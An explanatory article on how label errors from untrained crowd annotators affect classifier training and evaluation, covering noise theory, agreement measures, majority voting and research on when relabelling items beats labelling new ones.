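# Training classifiers on labels from untrained annotators, and what relabelling does to label quality

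## Labels, label errors and how they reach a classifier

A classifier is a program that sorts items into categories, such as emails into spam and not spam. Most classifiers get their sorting rule from supervised learning. A developer collects example items and has annotators, who can be people or AI systems, assign each one a category, called its label. The developer then runs a training procedure that searches for a rule that reproduces those labels.

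Training a classifier can take a very large number of labels, and experts are slow and expensive. Developers therefore send much of the labelling to people without professional training in the subject, often for a few cents a label, through online marketplaces such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. These annotators make mistakes. Whether the mistakes matter, and whether relabelling the same items is worthwhile, depends on the kind of mistake as well as the number.

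Labels affect a classifier through the training procedure. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, describes the most important such procedure, empirical risk minimisation, which picks the rule that differs from the labels on the fewest training examples, out of all the rules it could produce. Diochnos defines a rule's risk as how often it departs from the correct answers, and its disagreement rate as how often it departs from the labels, which may be faulty. Training minimises only the disagreement rate, although the developer wants the rule that makes the fewest errors on new items.

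Developers also hold back a second set of labelled items, the test set, and score the finished classifier on it. An error in a training label can make the classifier worse, while an error in a test label only makes the score wrong. Researchers who study faulty training labels usually avoid the second problem by testing on clean labels, as the survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes. These clean labels are called gold labels. They usually come from experts, and everyone treats them as correct, though they are sometimes wrong. A developer who buys both sets from the same annotators has no gold labels to test on.

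### Three kinds of label error

Label noise means errors in labels. An annotator's label accuracy, p, is the probability that one of their labels is correct, and their error rate is e = 1 − p. This rate doesn't show whether some labels are more likely to be wrong than others. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) sorts label errors by what their probability depends on.

Random flips come from lapses of attention or slips of the finger, and are equally likely on any item. Class-dependent errors are more common in one category than another. For example, annotators might miss 40% of harmful comments but wrongly flag only 5% of harmless ones. Item-dependent errors occur on particular items because of what those items look like. If most people mistake the husky in a photograph for a wolf, many annotators will label it "wolf". When many annotators make the same error on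 the same items for the same reason, they have a shared bias, and voting among them does not remove it.

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence on the mix of labelling errors. It uses a model from survey research that splits labelling error into parts due to the item, the annotator's lasting habits and temporary conditions such as tiredness. The data were 500 pairs of sentences. Four annotators judged whether the second sentence of each pair follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither, and the same four reviewed the labels two months later. Items differed from one another far more than annotators did. On the model's scale, the standard deviation was 0.74 across items, 0.30 across annotators and 0.22 across rounds of labelling. Ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of a label that departed from the consensus.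 On the model's coefficients, the probability of such a label was roughly 35% for ambiguous items and roughly 6% for others.

The ambiguity result deserves somewhat less weight because Chew and colleagues identified ambiguous items from the same annotations they used to measure errors, which creates part of the association. They also counted any departure from the consensus as an error, so if all four annotators made the same mistake, it would count as a correct label.

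### Why random flips need not ruin a classifier

Angluin and Laird (1988) gave the classic analysis of random flips in *Learning From Noisy Examples*. They assumed that each label is independently wrong with the same probability e, and that e is below one half.

Take all the comments that look alike to the classifier, and suppose that 90% of them really are harmful. If annotators flip 20% of labels at random, the share labelled harmful becomes 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%. Harmful is still the majority label, so a rule that follows the majority still gives the right answer. In general, if q is the true share and q′ the share among noisy labels, then

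q′ − ½ = (1 − 2e)(q − ½).

*Hypothesis Testing for Class-Conditional Label Noise* (2021) gives the short derivation. As long as e is below one half, the factor (1 − 2e) is positive, so the more likely class remains more likely, but by a smaller margin. At e = ½ the margin is zero and the labels carry no information.

Angluin and Laird made the same argument for whole rules. Suppose a rule is truly wrong on a fraction d of items. It disagrees with a noisy label in two situations: when the rule is wrong and the label is right, or when the rule is right and the label is wrong. The disagreement rate is therefore

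d(1 − e) + (1 − d)e = e + (1 − 2e)d.

A perfect rule disagrees with the labels at rate e, and worse rules disagree more, in the same order as they would with correct labels. Picking the rule that disagrees least is therefore still the right strategy, and the resulting classifier can be much more accurate than the people who labelled its training data.

Label noise increases the number of examples needed. It shrinks the gap between a good rule and a bad one by the factor (1 − 2e), and the number of observations needed to detect a gap against random variation grows as the inverse square of the gap. The number of examples needed therefore grows roughly as 1/(1 − 2e)².

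| Share of labels flipped (e) | Signal left (1 − 2e) | Examples needed, relative to clean labels |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.90 | 1.2 |
| 10% | 0.80 | 1.6 |
| 20% | 0.60 | 2.8 |
| 30% | 0.40 | 6.3 |
| 40% | 0.20 | 25 |
| 45% | 0.10 | 100 |

These multipliers show roughly how the number of labels needed grows, since the theorems behind them leave out constants. But the factor itself appears unavoidable in the worst case. *Crowdsourced PAC Learning under Classification Noise* (2019) gives it in an upper bound on the labels a learner needs, and *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016) proves a matching lower bound for learners that receive their examples in quantum form. That lower bound also applies to ordinary learners.

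The developer does not need to know e beforehand. The best rule disagrees with the labels at a rate of about e, so the lowest disagreement rate of any rule can serve as an estimate of e. Angluin and Laird's procedure starts with the guess that e is at most 1/4 and tests it against a sample. If the guess fails, the procedure raises the limit to 3/8, then 7/16 and so on, using larger samples, until a guess passes.

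All this assumes that the flips are independent and hit every item at the same rate, below one half. The items themselves must be undamaged and appear in their natural proportions. The training procedure must also be able to find the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels, on a sample that is large relative to the variety of rules it can choose from. Angluin and Laird showed that this search can be computationally intractable even for very simple families of rules. A large modern neural network, by contrast, can fit the training labels so closely that it reproduces the wrong ones, and the survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* reports that accuracy on clean items then drops significantly.

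However, the assumption that every item has an equal error rate usually fails with human annotators, because people find some items harder than others, as the sentence-pair data show. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) also calls item-dependent noise more realistic, but asserts this without measuring it. It adds that a common way of simulating such noise picks the pattern of errors at random, which may look nothing like the mistakes of human experts.

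### When errors follow the class or the item

Class-dependent errors are fairly harmless if the developer allows for them. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, studied labels that are flipped at one rate for positive items and another for negative items, where the two rates add up to less than 1. They proved that the best rule for the noisy labels differs from the best rule for clean labels only in its threshold.

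For the comment annotators who miss 40% of harmful items and wrongly flag 5% of harmless ones, their formula gives a new threshold of (0.5 − 0.05)/(1 − 0.4 − 0.05), or about 0.82. A classifier trained on these labels would flag a comment only when the chance that it is harmful exceeds 82%, instead of the correct 50%. More data of the same kind would not correct the threshold, but it returns to 50% if training counts a mistake on an item labelled harmful about twice as heavily as a mistake on an item labelled harmless. Natarajan and colleagues add that the developer can find the right weight without knowing the two error rates, by trying several weights on held-out data. On one artificial dataset, their methods stayed above 88% accuracy with 40% of the labels corrupted.

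Item-dependent errors can do worse damage, as a small example from Angluin and Laird shows. The correct label for every item is "positive", but annotators mislabel a rare sort of item, 10% of the total, 60% of the time and the rest 48% of the time. Overall, 49.2% of the labels are wrong, which is fewer than half. The correct rule disagrees with those 49.2%, while a rule that calls the rare sort negative disagrees with only 47.2%. The training procedure therefore picks the wrong rule, and does so more reliably with a bigger sample.

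The mechanism does not depend on the extreme error rates in that example. If annotators still mislabel 60% of the rare sort but only 5% of the common sort, their labels are almost 90% accurate overall. The wrong rule still fits those labels better, disagreeing with 8.5% of them, while the correct rule disagrees with 10.5%. The classifier therefore learns the wrong rule and misclassifies every rare item, a tenth of the total.

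Labels that are accurate on average can therefore still mislead a classifier. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) makes the stronger assumption that the two flip rates add up to less than 1 at every single item, so that the label stays informative there. A shared bias violates this assumption on some group of items. Deliberate sabotage is worse. Angluin and Laird cite a result of Kearns and Li on an adversary who controls both the items and the labels in some fraction of the examples. For a very wide range of problems, no learning procedure can then guarantee an error rate as low as that fraction.

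### What wrong test labels do to a score

The disagreement formula also applies to testing. With two categories, a classifier that is truly 95% accurate scores 86% if 10% of the test labels are wrong, independently of its own errors. It matches the label when both are right (0.95 × 0.90) or both are wrong (0.05 × 0.10).

A developer who takes that number literally will think the classifier's error rate is nearly three times what it really is. They may also conclude that the classifier is less accurate than the annotators, who are right 90% of the time, when it is more accurate. Even a perfect classifier would score only 90% against the annotators' labels.

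This kind of noise affects comparisons between classifiers somewhat less. A second classifier that is truly 90% accurate would score 82%, so the ranking is still correct and the gap shrinks from five points to four. A developer who knows e can recover the true error by subtracting e from the measured error and dividing the result by (1 − 2e). For the first classifier, this gives (0.14 − 0.10)/0.80 = 0.05, or 5%.

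None of this holds when the errors in the test labels are correlated with the classifier's errors. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) relates the error measured on noisy labels to the true error through a covariance, which captures whether the labels tend to be wrong on items the classifier gets right. The covariance is zero when every item has the same flip rate. Suppose that the same annotators labelled the training and test sets, that a shared bias made them mislabel 10% of items, and that a classifier has learned this bias perfectly. Its true accuracy is 90%, but it scores 100% on the test labels. A classifier with a true accuracy of 95%, whose errors are unrelated to the annotators' errors, scores 86%, so a developer who chooses by test score will ship the less accurate classifier.

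The remedy is to check the test labels. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) scores models against the original test labels and again after people have corrected the errors they could identify, leaving out items whose true label remained unclear.

### Agreement and Cohen's kappa

Without gold labels, the obvious check on annotators is whether they agree with each other. Raw agreement is a poor guide when one category is rare, because two people who almost always give the common answer will agree most of the time whatever they are looking at. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

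κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance alone would give.

Suppose two annotators read 1,000 comments. Each calls 95% of them harmless, and they agree on 92%. If they had labelled at random in those proportions, they would have agreed on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5%. Kappa is then (0.920 − 0.905)/(1 − 0.905), or about 0.16. It is this low because they hardly agree on the category the classifier is supposed to catch. Each flagged 50 comments as harmful, but only 10 of these were the same. If the two categories had been equally common, the same 92% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.84.

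This sensitivity to rarity is also the usual complaint about kappa. Two annotators who are each 95% accurate, with independent errors, have a kappa of about 0.81 when half the items are harmful and about 0.45 when one in twenty is. Their accuracy is the same in both cases, so kappas are hard to compare between datasets with different proportions of harmful items. A more basic limit is that kappa measures agreement, not accuracy, so annotators who share a strong bias can reach a very high kappa while making the same mistakes.

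### Ways to relabel

Developers who distrust their labels can have items labelled again. The simplest method is repeated labelling, in which several annotators label the same item independently, and either a majority vote picks the most frequent answer or a soft label records the split. Roh, Heo and Whang (2018), in *A Survey on Data Collection for Machine Learning*, present voting as the basic form of quality control. With selected repeats, developers collect extra labels only for doubtful items, such as those with split votes. This becomes iterative relabelling when each round of choosing and correcting guides the next. In a review, a second person sees the first label and confirms or changes it, which is quick but means the second judgement is not independent. Adjudication settles a disputed label by discussion or by the decision of a senior reviewer.

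The last way to correct labels is with a model. The method in *Error-Bounded Correction of Noisy Labels* (2020) trains a classifier on the noisy labels, then divides its confidence in each existing label by its confidence in the label it rates most likely. If the ratio falls below a set threshold, the method switches the label. This can catch random flips, which stand out against the pattern of similar items. It works much less well against a bias the annotators share, because a model that has learned the bias will assign high confidence to the wrong labels and may overwrite the few right ones.

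*Noise-Aware Framework for Correcting Corrupted Labels* (2026) uses two measures of whether label correction worked, the number of wrong labels that remain and the score on a clean test set of a classifier trained on the corrected data. Improving one doesn't always improve the other. With plenty of data, removing random flips may barely change the classifier, since training had already averaged most of them out, while fixing a smaller number of shared errors can change what it learns.

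## Five language tasks labelled by untrained workers in 2008

Mediocre labels can train a good classifier if their errors are random. In *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008) tested whether labels from anonymous strangers are good enough in practice. They bought 21,690 labels for $25.82, on five language tasks that already had expert labels for comparison.

The labels came from paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. A requester, anyone who wants work done, posts a batch of short web forms, sets a price for each and chooses how many different accounts should fill in each one. Workers pick the jobs they want and do as much as they like. The requester then approves or rejects the work and can add a bonus, while Amazon handles the payments.

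The requester knows each worker only by an ID. A worker can break the rules by using several accounts, so ten labels from ten accounts may not come from ten people. A requester can limit a job to workers who have passed a short test or have a good approval record. Screening matters because a few workers usually do a large share of a job, so one careless worker among them can add many bad labels.

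Snow and colleagues chose tasks they expected untrained people to find natural. They collected ten labels for each question, each one a number or a choice from a short list.

| Task | Items | What the worker did | Labels | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion ratings | 100 headlines | Rated six emotions from 0 to 100, and overall tone from −100 to 100 | 7,000 | $2.00 |
| Word similarity | 30 word pairs | Rated similarity from 0 to 10 | 300 | $0.20 |
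| Textual entailment | 800 sentence pairs | Chose whether the second sentence follows from the first | 8,000 | $8.00 |
| Event ordering | 462 verb pairs | Chose which event happened first | 4,620 | $13.86 |
| Word sense | 177 uses of "president" | Chose one of three meanings | 1,770 | $1.76 |

An entailment judgement cost a tenth of a cent. A worker who spent 15 seconds on each one would have earned about 24 cents an hour.

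### Agreement with the experts

For the emotion ratings, Snow and colleagues measured agreement by correlation, which is 1 when two sets of ratings rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. Across the six emotions, a single expert's ratings correlated at 0.58 on average with the mean of the other five experts, and a single worker's at 0.42. Over all seven scales, it took the averaged ratings of four workers, on average, to match one expert. Two workers were enough for anger, disgust and sadness, but joy took seven and surprise took nine.

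No number of workers up to ten was enough for fear, where one expert reached 0.711 and ten workers reached 0.689. A few more workers would probably have been enough. If one worker's ratings have correlation r with the experts' and ρ with another worker's, the average of n workers has a correlation with the experts of

r × √(n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)).

For fear, r is 0.418, and the result for ten workers implies that ρ is about 0.30. With these values, the formula gives a break-even point of about 15 workers. The predicted correlation levels off at about 0.77 as workers are added, because the workers share some errors and the experts' own ratings are noisy.

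The "experts" on this task may have been ordinary readers, like the untrained workers they were compared with. Strapparava and Mihalcea (2007) collected the experts' ratings for a research competition. They encouraged the six annotators to follow their "first intuition", and their paper, *SemEval-2007 Task 14*, mentions no training.

The instructions were also ambiguous. In *SWAT-MP*, Katz, Singleton and Wicentowski (2007) had untrained people rate headlines for the same competition, and some were unsure whether to rate the emotion of the reader or of the person in the headline. Their ratings correlated with the organisers' at 0.83 for overall tone, but at only 0.19 for fear and for surprise.

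On the other four tasks, the combined answers of ten workers came close to the gold labels:

- **Word similarity.** The workers' average ratings had a correlation of 0.952 with the published ones. An earlier study with ten people had reached 0.958. The whole job took less than 11 minutes.
- **Textual entailment.** The majority vote matched the gold label on 89.7% of pairs. Experts had agreed with each other on 91% of one part of the dataset and 96% of another.
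- **Event ordering.** The majority vote was right 94% of the time. There was no expert figure for this task, only an agreement of 0.77 on a harder version with fourteen possible answers.
- **Word sense.** The majority vote matched 99.4% of the gold labels, which is all but one. The exception was a sentence about the Egyptian president visiting Libya, which the gold label had marked as the head of a company. The workers voted nine to one against that label, and they were right. But the task was easy, since the best automatic system already scored 98%.

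Results can be much worse when workers have to mark words in running text. *NoiseBench* (2024) reports that in a dataset where 47 crowd workers marked names in about 400 news articles, the labels still had a noise share of 36.6% after a majority vote. Even a perfect method of combining the same answers would have left 15.3%, while expert labels usually have less than 10%.

### Weighting workers by their answers to gold items

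Some of the 2008 workers were very accurate, some were careless, and a few gave nearly random answers. A majority vote counts them all equally, so Snow and colleagues used gold items to work out how much weight to give each worker's answers.

Suppose that a worker says "yes" to 90% of the pairs where the right answer is yes, and to 30% of the pairs where it is no. A "yes" from this worker is three times as likely when the answer really is yes, so it adds log 3 to the case for yes. A "no" is seven times as likely when the answer really is no (70% against 10%), so it adds log 7 to the case for no. The method adds up these amounts for everyone who labelled the item:

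log-odds of yes = Σ log [P(worker's answer | yes) / P(worker's answer | no)].

This version treats yes and no as equally likely beforehand, as Snow and colleagues did. If a worker is equally accurate on yes and no items, their vote has a weight of log(p / (1 − p)), where p is their accuracy. The weight is 2.2 for someone who is right 90% of the time and 0.4 for someone who is right 60% of the time, so one good worker outweighs five poor ones. A vote from a worker who guesses has no weight, and a vote from one who is usually wrong counts toward the opposite answer.

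Averaged over groups of two to ten workers, this raised accuracy by 4.0 points on entailment and 3.4 points on event ordering. A similar method for numerical ratings improved the emotion correlations by only 0.6%.

Snow and colleagues tested this method with far more expert labels than the small amount they present it as needing. They divided the items into 20 parts and, for each part, assessed the workers on the other 19, which for entailment took about 760 of the 800 gold labels. With a few dozen gold items the gain would probably be smaller, because the estimates for each worker would be rougher. The method can discount a bad worker, but because it assumes that workers make their mistakes independently, it cannot remove a bias they share. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a way to estimate workers' error rates without gold items.

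Many requesters use gold items simply to exclude workers. *What you can cram into a single vector* (2018) used Mechanical Turk workers to spot odd or scrambled sentences, and collected at least ten judgements per sentence. It kept only the judgements of workers who had judged at least ten control sentences with at least 90% accuracy. On two of the three tasks, this left fewer than three judgements per sentence on average.

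Others test workers before the main job. *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems* (2020) describes an entry test in which workers had to find at least 70% of the known errors in a text, and were paid even if they failed. For *A Corpus with Multi-Level Annotations of Patients, Interventions and Outcomes* (2018), researchers required a 90% approval rate, blocked workers who ignored the instructions and invited the best ones back at higher pay.

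Someone other than a top specialist can supply the answers used for screening. In *If in a Crowdsourced Data Annotation Pipeline, a GPT-4* (2024), a doctoral student in informatics stood in for a busy biomedical expert and labelled items to identify poor workers on a biomedical task.

Screening makes labels more expensive than they first appear. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), researchers studying how people interpret "they" had to disregard 23 of their 41 crowd workers. The nominal price was $40.98 per 100 examples, or about 41 cents each. In 2008, ten entailment judgements on a sentence pair cost one cent.

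### Training a model on the labels

Snow and colleagues also tested whether the workers' emotion ratings could train a very simple model. Each word gets the average score of the training headlines that contain it, and a new headline gets the average score of its words, excluding words absent from the training headlines. If "bomb" appears in two training headlines that scored 60 and 80 for fear, its fear score is 70.

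The researchers trained each model on 100 headlines and tested it on 900 others. They trained six models, each on a different expert's ratings, and compared each model's predictions with the average ratings of the other five experts. They tested the models trained on workers' ratings against the same averages.

The average correlation over the seven scales was 0.122 for models trained on one expert's labels, 0.137 for models trained on one worker label per headline, and 0.191 for the model trained on the average of ten workers' labels. The models trained on one worker label per headline scored higher than the single-expert models on five of the seven scales, although the difference on surprise was only 0.061 to 0.060. On joy, the ten-worker model scored slightly lower than the single-expert models.

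This result is odd because a single worker's ratings agreed with the experts less well than a single expert's did, on every scale. Snow and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that the reason is diversity. One expert's biases run through that expert's whole training set, while a "set" of worker labels can come from several people, whose biases partly cancel out. If they are right, the experiment is mostly evidence that a mixed group is better than one person, and only weak evidence about how experts compare with non-experts.

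The models were also very weak. A correlation of 0.122 means that the predictions account for about 1.5% of the variation in the ratings, and 0.191 means about 3.6%. A hundred headlines are too few for a model that has to learn the emotional content of each word separately. Snow and colleagues based their system on a similar one built by Katz and colleagues, who found even 250 headlines too few and so had untrained people label 1,000 more. Their published results average about 0.15 across the seven scales with 100 training headlines and 0.27 with 1,000.

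With models this weak, the difference between 0.122 and 0.137 could easily depend on which 100 headlines were in the training set. Snow and colleagues tried only one set and gave no margins of error. The improvement from using ten worker labels per headline instead of one is larger and easier to believe, since averaging reduces random errors. But it took ten times as many labels, and the same money could have bought one label each for 1,000 headlines.

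A fairer comparison would use the same number of people for each training set and the same number of labels per headline. With the six experts' ratings, Snow and colleagues could have trained one model on a mixture of three experts' labels and another on a mixture of three workers' labels, then tested both against the other three experts. They would also have needed a larger training set and several samples of headlines. The actual design did favour the experts in one way, because the test labels came from people who had rated the headlines under the same instructions as the training expert, and any habits they shared should have helped the expert-trained models.

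### Later comparisons of crowd and expert labels

Later researchers have compared crowd and expert training labels on other tasks, with mixed results. They usually report an F1 score, which is high only when a model finds most of the items it should and wrongly flags few others. *Crowdsourcing Ground Truth for Medical Relation Extraction* (2017) trained models to recognise statements in medical text, such as a statement that a drug treats a disease. The model trained on crowd labels had an F1 of 0.854, and the one trained on expert labels had 0.832.

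*Predicting Annotation Difficulty to Improve Task Routing and Model Performance* (2019) reports an advantage for expert labels in another medical task and suggests two reasons why earlier studies had found none. The earlier studies used medical students as experts, while this one used people with advanced medical degrees, and its task appeared to be harder.

Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues (2026), in *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, varied the difficulty of the task directly. They collected several sets of labels for the same 1,000 sentences from German restaurant reviews. For one set, three workers on Prolific, another crowd-work platform, labelled each sentence, and a majority vote decided the label. The workers earned £9 an hour. A doctoral student with experience of the task produced another set. Donhauser and colleagues trained several models on each set and tested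 them on 924 sentences that two experienced annotators had labelled.

In the easier task, annotators chose what a sentence was about, such as food or service, and whether the opinion was positive, negative or neutral. Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, scored 85.6 out of 100 with crowd labels and 86.4 with expert labels. In the harder task, annotators also marked the exact words that named the thing being judged. The same model scored 65.5 with crowd labels and 71.5 with expert labels. The gap was wider for another method, which used an older model called T5 and scored 51.3 with crowd labels and 64.0 with expert labels. The workers often marked too many words or split up phrases, and they agreed with each other far less than on the easier task.

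The crowd labels had the advantage of three opinions per sentence instead of one. But the expert was correcting labels that he or she had helped to curate, so some of the gap may reflect the expert's familiarity with the dataset's conventions, such as how many words to mark.

Modern language models also start with much more knowledge than the 2008 model did. In *Improving hate speech detection with large language models*, Umansky, Kubli and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, to separate harmful from harmless comments on Swiss news sites. The model had an F1 of 0.79 before they gave it any labelled examples. They then fine-tuned it (trained it further) on the same 100 or 250 comments with labels from five groups. Three people from each group labelled every comment, and they used the majority label.

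Labels from trained research assistants raised the model's F1 to as much as 0.83. These assistants were the only group whose labels, at 0.84, were better than the model's original answers. Labels from two groups of crowd workers, one of activists and one of volunteers did not reliably improve the model, and some made it worse.

The word-averaging model of 2008 was trained from scratch, so even poor labels could improve it. GPT-4o-mini could already do the task fairly well, and a few hundred labels that were worse than its own answers could do little to improve it. Thousands of crowd labels might have helped if enough of the errors were random, but Umansky and colleagues did not test this. Ordinary fine-tuning would not separate the good labels from the bad because, as *REALM* (2026) points out, it treats every label as equally reliable, whoever supplied it.

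## Repeated labelling tested against buying new examples

Snow and colleagues bought ten labels for each of 100 headlines, when the same money could have bought one label for each of 1,000. In *Get Another Label?*, Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008) studied whether a developer with a fixed budget and cheap, unreliable annotators should label the same items again or label new ones. In *Repeated Labeling Using Multiple Noisy Labelers*, Ipeirotis, Provost and colleagues (2010) redid the experiments with a more robust measure of performance and added new ways to choose which items to relabel.

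### How much a majority vote improves a label

Suppose that k annotators label the same item, that k is odd so there are no ties, and that each annotator is right with probability p, independently of the others. The majority vote is right when fewer than half of them are wrong. Its accuracy, q, is therefore

q = Σ C(k, i) × p^(k−i) × (1 − p)^i, summed over i = 0, 1, …, (k − 1)/2,

where i is the number of wrong labels and C(k, i) is the number of ways to choose which annotators are wrong. With three annotators and p = 0.7, all three are right 34.3% of the time and exactly two are right 44.1% of the time, so the vote is right 78.4% of the time.

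| Accuracy of one label (p) | Vote of 3 | Vote of 5 | Vote of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.352 | 0.317 | 0.247 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.6 | 0.648 | 0.683 | 0.753 |
| 0.7 | 0.784 | 0.837 | 0.922 |
| 0.8 | 0.896 | 0.942 | 0.988 |
| 0.9 | 0.972 | 0.991 | >0.999 |

Each extra pair of labels improves label quality less than the pair before. Good annotators make few errors to correct, and when annotators are barely better than guessing, the combined label improves slowly even with many votes.

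When annotators are right less than half the time (p < 0.5), more votes make the label worse. Few annotators are that bad overall, but many are that bad on particular items. The annotators in the earlier example mislabel 60% of a rare sort of item, which makes up a tenth of the total, and 5% of everything else. Replacing their single labels with votes of five raises overall accuracy from 89.5% to 93.1%, so a developer who checked only that figure would think repeated labelling had worked, even though accuracy on the rare items falls from 40% to 32%.

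When annotators differ in skill, a majority vote can also be less accurate than the best annotator alone. Sheng and colleagues worked out the case of three annotators with accuracies p − d, p and p + d. If these are 60%, 70% and 80%, the vote is right 78.8% of the time. Weighting annotators by skill avoids this loss, but the developer first has to find out which annotators are more accurate.

### Repeats against new items in simulation

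To test how better labels affect a classifier, Ipeirotis and colleagues used eight public datasets with known correct labels, including records of mushrooms, spam emails and thyroid patients. They set aside 30% of each dataset for testing and hid the labels of the rest. Each time they simulated buying a label, they received the correct one with probability p and the opposite one otherwise. They trained decision trees, which classify an item through a series of questions about its features, and tested them on correct labels. They averaged the results of each experiment over 50 random divisions of the data.

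They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that the classifier ranks a random positive item above a random negative one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The 2008 experiments had used accuracy, on twelve datasets with ten repeats.

In the simplest comparison, new items cost nothing and the developer paid only for labels. On the mushroom data, with p = 0.6 and 100 items already labelled once, buying more labels for those 100 items gave a better classifier than buying one label each for new items. With p = 0.8 and 50 items, labelling new items gave the better classifier. Repeated labelling soon made nearly all 50 labels correct, after which more labels added nothing, and 50 mushrooms were too few for the classifier to learn the rule. The other datasets gave similar results. Repeated labelling worked better when the labels were poor and the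 classifier already had enough items that a few more would improve it little.

The win for repeats at p = 0.6 is surprising, because if the number of examples needed grows as 1/(1 − 2e)², labelling new items should take fewer labels. At p = 0.6, single labels require 25 times as many examples as clean labels. Taking the majority of three labels per item reduces the multiplier to 11.4 but triples the labels per item, so the total is 34 times as many labels. Single labelling also requires fewer labels in total than majority voting with any larger odd number of votes, for any p between one half and 1. If items are free, a learner that averages out random errors does best with one label per item.

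Decision trees are not very good at averaging out errors. A tree keeps dividing its training items into smaller groups, and in a small enough group, one or two wrong labels can determine the prediction. Voting over repeated labels averages out some of the errors that the tree does not. This is probably why repeated labelling did better than buying new examples, and later experiments with other classifiers support this explanation.

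### What an item costs before anyone labels it

Obtaining items usually costs money, because someone has to take the photographs or extract the product descriptions from web pages before an annotator sees them. Sheng and colleagues express this as a cost ratio, ρ, the cost of obtaining an item divided by the cost of one label. An item with k labels then costs as much as ρ + k labels.

At ρ = 3, an item with one label costs 4 and an item with five labels costs 8. A developer who buys five labels per item gets half as many items for the same money, but at p = 0.6 the labels are 68% accurate instead of 60%. In the 2010 simulations, buying five labels per item produced better classifiers on seven of the eight datasets and tied on the other. The advantage of repeated labelling grew as items became more expensive relative to labels.

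The 1/(1 − 2e)² rule gives a rough break-even point even for learners that average well. Buying three labels per item is better than buying one when an unlabelled item costs more than about 0.7 times the price of a label at p = 0.6, 1.0 times at p = 0.7, 1.7 times at p = 0.8 and 4.1 times at p = 0.9. One label is therefore often enough for a comment copied from a website. If a medical scan costs far more than a non-expert's opinion of it, and the annotators' errors are independent, labelling it only once would waste most of the money spent on the scan.

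Ipeirotis and colleagues also compared majority votes with soft labels, where the tree is given a weighted copy of an item for each label the item received. When every item got the same number of labels, soft labels did better than majority votes on all eight datasets at p = 0.6, but no better at p = 0.8. When the developer chose which items to relabel, soft labels no longer helped consistently, and on the thyroid data they made the classifier much worse.

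### Choosing which items to relabel

Giving every item the same number of labels wastes many of them, since an item with five identical labels hardly needs a sixth. Sheng and colleagues tried relabelling the items with the most evenly split votes instead. This helped at first, but then did worse than relabelling every item in turn.

The rule fails because it treats a split vote as an uncertain answer. With p = 0.6, an item with 600 positive and 400 negative labels is almost certainly positive, but its votes will always look split, so the rule keeps selecting it for more labels. Once an item has three identical labels, the rule never selects it again, even though those labels are all wrong about 23% of the time if the two categories are equally common.

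A better score has to take account of how many votes there are as well as how they split. Suppose an item has a positive and b negative labels. The method treats the long-run share of positive labels for that item as unknown, and starts by assuming that every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After the votes, the probabilities of the possible values follow a Beta distribution with parameters a + 1 and b + 1. The uncertainty score is the probability that the true share lies on the other side of one half from the current majority:

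S_label = min{I(a + 1, b + 1), 1 − I(a + 1, b + 1)},

where I is the part of the Beta distribution that lies below 0.5. The developer relabels the items with the highest scores.

| Votes | Majority share | Uncertainty score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 67% | 0.31 |
| 3 to 0 | 100% | 0.063 |
| 60 to 40 | 60% | 0.023 |
| 5 to 0 | 100% | 0.016 |

An item with a 60–40 split now ranks below one with three identical labels, so the procedure stops relabelling the first and eventually checks the second. The procedure does not require p, but it assumes that annotators are right more often than wrong.

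This score looks at each item separately, although similar items usually have the same correct label. Ipeirotis and colleagues therefore added a score from a classifier. They trained a random forest, a set of decision trees, on the current labels and averaged its members' estimates of the probability that each item is positive. The model's uncertainty is highest when this average, m, is near one half:

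S_model = 0.5 − |m − 0.5|.

The combined score is √(S_label × S_model), which is high only when both the votes and the model leave the answer in doubt.

They compared these rules at p = 0.6, starting with three labels per item and adding two at a time. Relabelling everything in turn averaged 0.770 across the datasets and the course of labelling, compared with 0.789 for the Beta score, 0.809 for the model's score and 0.823 for the combined score. The combined score beat relabelling in turn on every dataset, but the model's score alone did worse than relabelling in turn on the tic-tac-toe data. A refined Beta score, which estimates how common each category is, helped mainly when one category was rare.

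The model helps because it learns from the same faulty labels that it checks. A wrong label conflicts with the labels of similar items, which makes the model less certain in that region. A model trained on perfect labels was worse at choosing which items to relabel, because it kept picking the same few intrinsically difficult items whether or not their labels were wrong.

This works much less well when annotators share a bias, because their votes agree and the model has learned the same mistake, so neither score identifies the mislabelled items. The simulations could not reveal this problem because their errors were independent and equally likely on every item. Ipeirotis and colleagues list correlated errors among the things an experiment with real annotators would need to examine.

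### Results that favour single labels

Lin, Mausam and Weld (2014), in *To Re(label), or Not To Re(label)*, ran a similar simulation on twelve datasets and found that relabelling improved the classifier on only five. Their annotators were right 55% of the time. Voting stopped as soon as one answer had a majority, so an item needed a third label only if the first two disagreed. At p = 0.75, this method gives the same answers as a vote of three but uses about 2.4 labels on average.

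To explain the mixed results, they looked at how flexible the classifier is. Suppose a classifier has to learn from people's ages who is a senior citizen, and the correct rule is everyone over 65. If it can learn only a single age threshold, a few wrong labels hardly move the threshold, and examples of more people help to locate it. If it can divide the ages into any number of separate ranges, it may create a range for every wrong label, so it gains much more from having its labels corrected.

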